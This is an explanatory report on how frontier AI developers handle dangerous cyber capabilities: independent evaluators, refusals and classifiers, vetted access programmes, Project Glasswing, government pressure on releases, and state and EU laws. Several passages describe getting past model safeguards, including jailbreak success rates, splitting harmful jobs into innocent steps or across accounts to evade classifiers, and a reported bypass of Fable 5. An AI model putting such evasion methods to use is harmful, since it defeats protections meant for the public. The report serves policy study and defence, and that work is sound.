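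Financial auditors have long faced this conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and approved accounts that hid its debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act requires a listed American company's independent directors, rather than its executives, to appoint the auditor and set the auditor's pay. It also bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it created a board to inspect audit firms.

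The first of these rules would fit the accord easily, since each company has already promised an independent board committee to receive the auditor's reports. But the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the committees are due to meet. Unless a company already has a suitable committee, as OpenAI does, its executives will probably choose the auditor.

A ban on selling other services would exclude some current evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may do valuable work, but it is helping to build what it assesses. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that accountants' rules would probably disqualify METR too. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies,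 and that it works from a shared centre that hosts some of them. Applying these rules strictly now might leave very few people who could do the evaluations.

Changing who pays evaluators may be easier than finding ones without friends in the industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar pool. Rechecking would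 be harder than it is for factory emissions, because a second team may elicit a different performance from the same model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess models for the classified cyber threshold, because their contracts restrict outside work and they don't rely on developers' money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal follows the example of FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for government use, in which outside assessors examine a service's security and officials decide whether to authorise it. But the centres depend on the Defense Department, and Anthropic, which has been in a public dispute with the department over military uses of AI, might not consider them neutral.

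None of these payment rules would address an evaluator's dependence on developers for access. METR reported raising around $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it hardly needs fees from a developer, but it can't study an unreleased model unless the developer lets it in. Transluce, which takes no payment, hopes for broader access to OpenAI in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it after seeing the first report. An evaluator that writes a harsh report could lose the chance to do another, even if nobody at the company threatens it.

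Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke the authority it gives METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. A month after that criticism, Anthropic promised not to veto METR's reports, which answers part of the objection. A company that dismissed METR after a bad report would also attract a lot of attention. That protection is probably strongest while the public is watching, and it is weaker for a small evaluator whose dismissal few people would notice.

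## What companies do when a model crosses the threshold

A developer whose model crosses a cyber threshold usually adds safeguards and releases the model, but limits its hacking abilities to selected users. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, after several weeks of delay and two days after rating it Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work.

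Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview. It did not release the model to the general public, even though its policy had no cyber threshold.

### Safeguards in the model

The most thorough safeguard would be to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. A developer can try to make a trained model lose a specific ability (called unlearning) or train it on plausible falsehoods. The Frontier Model Forum describes both methods as largely experimental and not widely used against cyber misuse. They would also make the model less useful to defenders, since a model without knowledge of how attackers get past a login page would be bad at writing a secure one.

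Developers therefore rely on trained refusals. They show the model examples of requests to decline, then reward it for handling similar requests safely. The ability remains in the model, so a user may still get past the refusals with a jailbreak. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who tried a dozen such requests could expect about one to work.

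### Safeguards around the model

Developers add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Some classifiers read the model's internal activity instead of its text, which takes less computation. Attackers can try to evade classifiers by splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts.

Account monitoring might flag a user who asks dozens of questions in an hour, each more specific about the same exploit technique. Monitoring requires records, so Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days. That could be a problem for a security firm that has promised to keep vulnerabilities in its clients' systems confidential.

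Neither method can establish whether a user has permission to attack a system. Anthropic acknowledges this in its rules for Claude Fable 5, the public version of its next Mythos-class model. The rules sort cyber requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited:** ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and hiding from security software. The classifiers should block all of these.
- **High-risk dual use:** penetration testing (breaking into a client's system with permission), exploit development, and finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. Anthropic blocks these too, until it can better identify legitimate users.
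- **Low-risk dual use:** scanning public systems, or finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic blocks a large fraction of these as a "safety margin".
- **Benign:** secure programming, installing patches and investigating break-ins. Blocks here are mistakes.

The second group makes up much of a professional tester's daily work. Identity checks are the main way to restore testers' access to it, but applicants have to document who they are and what they do. OpenAI has also required individuals in its programme to use hardware security keys since September. The checks can also fail, because people fake credentials, change jobs or misuse access that their employer obtained honestly.

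### Safeguards outside the model

Developers can also make attacks less likely to succeed, whichever model the attacker uses, by finding flaws in software and warning its owner privately. By convention, they publish the details 90 days later, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that customers have time to install it.

A company can also share information about attackers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to send it threat reports before publishing them. These measures don't block legitimate work, but they add work for the people who have to read each warning and write the patch.

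### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 other launch partners: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic also provided usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that more than 200 companies and governments had access by early June.

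The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers patched both before Anthropic described them.

Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

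Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 91 per cent as real flaws but only 62 per cent as serious.

Patching was much slower. The May figures for fixes come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The later figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck.

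| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | Nearly five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 in Anthropic's ledger, 421 on its dashboard |

In May, Anthropic said the number of fixes was low partly because most of the 90-day period remained. By the time of Garrity's count, that period had ended, or nearly ended, for all 1,596 of the early reports. Even if all 421 fixes had been for those reports, about three-quarters of the reports would still have had no fix.

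The figures are also in doubt. Garrity could not reconcile the ledger with the dashboard, and found that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the ledger lists as fixed. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking the public to trust it. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but this doesn't explain why the totals disagree.

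### Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, and the public got Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detect one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. The user therefore still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 can and will provide.

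Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. But most people never ask about hacking, so the average is a poor measure of the effect on security workers. Anthropic tells them on its help page to expect "high fallback rates".

The safeguards did well in tests before the release. When testers made no attempt to evade them, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks. It complied with none of the single harmful requests that an outside tester sent using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the faults they find, produced no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours of testing. However, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

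Within three days of the release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Export controls then led Anthropic to suspend the model until 1 July. The company found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws, so the bypass gave attackers very little uplift. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so it inconveniences programmers to prevent something that other models would do anyway.

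### OpenAI's vetted access

*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) launched a programme for vetting security workers on the day OpenAI announced that it would treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High. By May the programme had three levels, which *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates with a published flaw in React, a tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a working exploit, which a defender might need to check a patch, and offered safer help, such as a program to detect vulnerable versions. For a vetted user, it wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, built a tool to run the exploit against a live website and tried it on a local copy. The request gave only the website's address and no proof of who owned it, so OpenAI was relying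 on its vetting of the user.

In August OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers of a programme called Daybreak. Blue removes the filters around its general models for defensive work, and Red gives access to models trained for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often each completed advanced requests, such as building exploit chains or bypassing a login:

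| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference here because the model's trained refusals alone blocked nearly every request. But the same model refused only 59 per cent of requests in the jailbreak tests. The two tests used different requests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that trained refusals stop defenders who ask plainly more reliably than attackers who disguise their requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

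OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker higher permissions. It also found at least five flaws in a mobile operating system, three critical ones in a database, and two in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. When OpenAI announced these findings, the only fix it reported was Google's.

### Whether defenders gain a lead

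Anthropic argues that early access gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar models. For this to work, software makers must write patches and customers must install them within that time. Suppose the maker of the water company's login program finds a flaw with Mythos Preview, spends three weeks confirming it and two weeks writing a patch, and customers take another three months to install the patch. If criminals get a comparable model after six months, the flaw is of little use to them, because the whole process took about 18 weeks. If they get one after ten weeks, the patch has been out for five weeks, but many customers haven't installed it, and the criminals can study the patch to locate the flaw.

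Anthropic said serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. By 22 May, however, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them. If the average covers only patched flaws, it leaves out the slowest cases. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

Companies fixing their own code did better. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The lead seems real for firms with paid security teams, such as Mozilla, and much smaller for software that depends on volunteers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published figures on how quickly customers install the patches. Faster patching also gives customers more work. One Palo Alto Networks release had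 more than five times the usual number of patches. Three security organisations said in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI.

Defenders' head start was also short, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which could complete the same 32-step simulated attack as Mythos Preview, about two weeks after Glasswing began. From then on, defenders' advantage depended partly on OpenAI's safeguards, and it will shrink further as models that anyone can download catch up. People without permission can also gain access to a restricted model. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised use of Mythos Preview through an outside supplier.

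Staged release looks better than giving everyone an unrestricted model on the same day, because every flaw patched early is one fewer for attackers to exploit. But it also creates a long list of known, unpatched flaws, which would be very valuable to a thief. Keeping the list secret doesn't stop others from finding the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

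### The advantage to chosen partners

Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. They had good reason to, since a bank with access could search its own systems for flaws months before a rival could. Several launch partners, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could also help them win customers.

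When a partner fixes shared software such as Linux, everyone benefits, including people without access to the model. This is the best argument for giving access first to the companies that make such software. The argument doesn't apply when a partner uses the model to secure its own network or improve a product it sells.

Both developers have since widened access. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced products that run the model in the background and return only a result, such as a suggested patch, so customers cannot direct the model to write an exploit. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access.

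The early partners have kept some of their advantage. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) opened three tiers of access to applicants in October. Glasswing members moved into the top tier without new approval for current models, while Anthropic reviews new applicants to that tier with the US government. Independent researchers can get only the lowest tier. Anthropic was already building Mythos 5 into partners' security products in August, but in October it was not yet reviewing new applications to build such products. Anthropic also sells its own security product, Claude Security, so it may be deciding which of its competitors can use its best model. When it launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best host for such work.

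## Government pressure and the laws that make promises binding

No US law requires a frontier AI developer to get permission before releasing a model. But in June 2026, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a third. How voluntary the arrangements are therefore depends on what happens to a company that refuses. State and European laws instead turn parts of a company's own published framework into legal duties.

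### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, including those inside the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

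According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not specify the danger. Officials had learned of a method Amazon's researchers had used to get past Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. This supports Anthropic's account of the danger, though the company ran the tests itself.

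Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China. This one cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China (15 C.F.R. § 744.22) and a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)). The regulation is an odd basis for a ban that also covered users in Britain and Canada.

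Letting someone use a model may not count as an export at all. Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because the rules do not count a theoretical chance of extracting technology as a release.

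Rozenshtein thought the government's legal position was at least plausible, because some of the model's answers, such as working attack code, might be controlled technology. But on that theory, Commerce could justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters failed to block those answers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

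A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, so the courts may never settle the question. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block Amazon's method and had promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research.

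Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in his letter ending the controls, reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic should "fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic's promises were still formally voluntary, but the company could now lose its foreign customers if it broke them.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

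While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to a small group of partners. Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 partners and that Sam Altman had told employees the government was approving access customer by customer.

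OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version of the model was below the company's Critical threshold for cyber. That version had found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but had not built a complete exploit on its own. OpenAI's framework therefore allowed a general release with safeguards, which the company had planned. The government's threshold was not due until August. Neither threshold explains why the model was held back, and officials published no other standard that it had failed.

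CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. OpenAI had said from the start that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

### Whether this is licensing

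The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system. In its view, officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It also says OpenAI agreed to their request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) largely agrees and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for a licence.

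A White House official rejected this description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official pointed to the clause in Executive Order 14409 that rules out a mandatory licence. OpenAI also described its decision as voluntary.

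The official is right about the order, which gives the government no power to stop a release. But the letter to Anthropic imposed an actual licence requirement under a different law. If Sacks's account is correct, Anthropic had also declined a government request, and the government responded by restricting its models. A company deciding whether to accept the next request would reasonably consider that, even if the official asking made no threat.

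One case is limited evidence. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, so it may have been punishing a company it disliked rather than regulating all such models. Officials may also have sincerely believed the bypass was dangerous. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action might have been legitimate and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model. It wants Congress to require public disclosure and access to the courts whenever a president does so.

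Calling the arrangement a licence may make it sound more orderly than it is. A company seeking a licence to sell a new medicine knows what evidence to submit and can challenge a refusal. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report critics' concern that an informal system without published criteria or appeals lets the government discriminate between companies. OpenAI had no standard it could use to show that GPT-5.6 was fit for release.

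### Export control and procurement

Export control is the government's quickest means of pressure. The Commerce Department can restrict a single company by letter, without a public consultation. A ban on foreign users can also force a developer to close a model to Americans if it cannot tell the two groups apart. The developer could weaken this pressure by verifying its customers' nationality, but it would still lose its foreign sales and perhaps the help of its foreign researchers.

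The other main power is procurement, the government's choice of what to buy. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, describes how the administration used it against Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which also barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

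That dispute was about contract terms rather than cyber thresholds, but it shows that procurement restrictions can also affect which models military contractors use. An aircraft manufacturer that uses Claude to write software might have to remove it from its military projects, even if the manufacturer has no complaint about the model. The developer can still sell to everyone else under such restrictions, whereas the export order cut off all Fable 5 users within hours. Both measures can also worry investors, and Anthropic had confidentially filed to list its shares earlier that June.

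### The request to pause cryptography research

By December the government's concern had moved from releases to research. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies did so.

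On 5 December, the day before that report, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement that announced no pause (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said these were not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's new encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They argued that the research gives defenders time to act and that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

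On 8 December, the NSA disputed accounts that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), so the public has conflicting versions of what the agency wanted. If the companies did turn down a request, that is some evidence that they can refuse without immediate punishment. But they may instead have paused part of the work privately, and they did agree to keep the details secret.

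Companies' cyber thresholds offered little guidance here because they mostly concern software flaws and network attacks, and a mathematical discovery about encryption might not cross any of them. VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" through NSA reviews that the public knows little about. He doesn't name the models, but if his report is accurate, the White House's July statement that companies alone decide on releases is no longer true.

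### What the laws require

State and European laws are more predictable than a letter from the Commerce Department because developers can read them in advance. The three laws below require a developer to set its own thresholds, and they make some of its written commitments legally binding. None of them sets a level of hacking ability at which a model becomes illegal.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
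|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since January 2026 | Due in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| **Main developers covered** | Over 10<sup>26</sup> training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same, after amendments | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| **Thresholds** | The company explains how it sets and assesses them | Much the same | Signers of the code define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities |
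| **Cyber** | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Much the same | Large-scale attacks, including help to human attackers |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 comes closest to turning a voluntary promise into a binding one. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a framework, breaks the one it has, or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. Suppose a company's framework requires an outside team to test every model at its upper cyber threshold, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date. The state can now take the company to court for this, whereas in 2024 it would have risked only embarrassment.

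The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to ten named tests can be fined for running nine, but a violation is much harder to prove if the developer committed only to "appropriate" testing. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep their older safety policies separate from the documents they wrote to comply with the law. A firm promise that appears only in an older policy may be harder to enforce, although a misleading statement about catastrophic risk could still break the law wherever the company made it.

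The cyber part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and in which the model carried out the attack with no meaningful human oversight. If the student from the earlier example used a model to shut down a region's water supply and directed the model at each step, the attack would probably fall outside this part of the definition, however much damage it did. Yet the Frontier Model Forum says uplift to unskilled attackers is one of the two dangers its members' thresholds typically cover.

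New York's legislature initially passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law, though developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents.

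The European code deals with cyber most directly. It lists "cyber offence" as one of four risks that every signer of its safety chapter must assess, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The definition includes making attacks much easier for unskilled people and automating the discovery of flaws, so it would cover the student. For each risk, the signer must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signer must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and hold back or withdraw the model if that risk is not acceptable.

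Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign still have to show in some other way that they meet the AI Act's requirements. The European Commission can test a model itself and, if necessary, order its developer to restrict or recall it. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the largest fine would be €1.2 billion. The $1 million fine under California's SB 53 would be a minor expense for the same company, so the law probably relies more on the embarrassment of a public case than on the fine.

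### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also sue over harm without showing that a company broke its framework. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

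A developer could follow its framework exactly, wherever it set its thresholds, and still lose a lawsuit over foreseeable harm if a court decided that a careful company would have done more. The threat of such lawsuits may discourage the vague wording that SB 53 rewards, because a weak framework would be poor evidence of care. But a detailed framework could help the state prove that the company knew about a danger. Lawsuits are also slow and come after the harm, so they work mainly by making other companies more careful.

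### Proposals for mandatory testing

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, to override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress overrode SB 53 without imposing an equivalent duty to follow a published framework, American developers' promises would lose much of the legal force they have gained. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported in December that AI bills were still in committee, with a new Congress due in January.

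Some developers have asked for mandatory rules. In June an OpenAI executive said the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, because no single laboratory should make such decisions alone. This proposal would mainly change who judges a model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training before a model is finished. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

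*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Kahn reported that by June Sacks had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means shaping the rules to suit itself. The objection has some force because compliance costs do not shrink in proportion to a company's size. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million per model, a developer earning $50 billion a year would spend 0.01 per cent of its revenue on them, but one earning $50 million would spend 10 per cent. A start-up with six months of money left may also not survive a three-month wait.

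Legislators can exempt small companies, as California does with its revenue limit. But a small company can build a model that is very good at hacking, and a revenue exemption would leave that model uncovered. A threshold based on capability would cover it, but every developer would have to run at least a basic test. Public funding could reduce the cost of testing, but not the delay it causes.

The present system favours large companies too. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that voluntary arrangements let leading developers help write the rules, and that informal deals with officials may suit them better than a comprehensive law. It also argues that making this particular process mandatory would entrench them further. A law's effect on smaller rivals would therefore depend on details such as whether it includes the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that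 De Mooy proposed for the NSA's reviews.

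## Whether companies have kept their promises

Most of the 20 developers that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework have done so, but eight apparently had not by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Publication is the easiest part to check. A framework may be too vague to break, and a company may not follow a precise one. There is less evidence on whether frameworks are precise, and least on whether companies follow them, because outsiders can read a framework but can rarely watch a company apply it.

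### Who published a framework

METR covered three safety frameworks in its first survey, in August 2024, and twelve in December 2025. Williams and Freund still counted twelve in early 2026 in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six signers that had not published a frontier safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung Electronics also signed, and neither is on METR's list.

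Some of the published frameworks leave out the central Seoul promise, which was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't reduce enough. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. Only six had both, so fewer than a third of the 20 signers had put the whole promise into their policy.

### Whether a framework is specific enough to break

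Stelling and colleagues, at SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them (which includes setting thresholds), treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process. A framework got 0 per cent on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 per cent for meeting the highest standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm wording such as "we will".

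The median score was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. The table lists these scores alongside METR's findings on halting.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis, including thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment? | Conditions for halting development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | 34% | 21% | Yes | Yes |
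| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | No | No |

Thresholds were among the weakest parts. Eight companies scored 10 per cent or less for putting numbers in their capability thresholds, and none stated the risk it would tolerate as both a probability and a severity.

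No company scored above 10 per cent on setting measurable standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that jailbreaks must succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. This gap matters for cyber because a model over the threshold can still be sold if its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, but outsiders had no published pass mark to compare that with.

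The promises to halt development were also weak. The top score for having a clear policy on this was 50 per cent, shared by four companies. One of them, xAI, says in its framework only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents, not their behaviour, against a standard they call aspirational, so a low score does not show that a company is careless. A company could also score well with a threshold set far too high. Rankings change when behaviour counts. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. SaferAI also discloses that it helped to write the framework of G42, which Stelling and colleagues ranked third.

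### Whether companies did what they said

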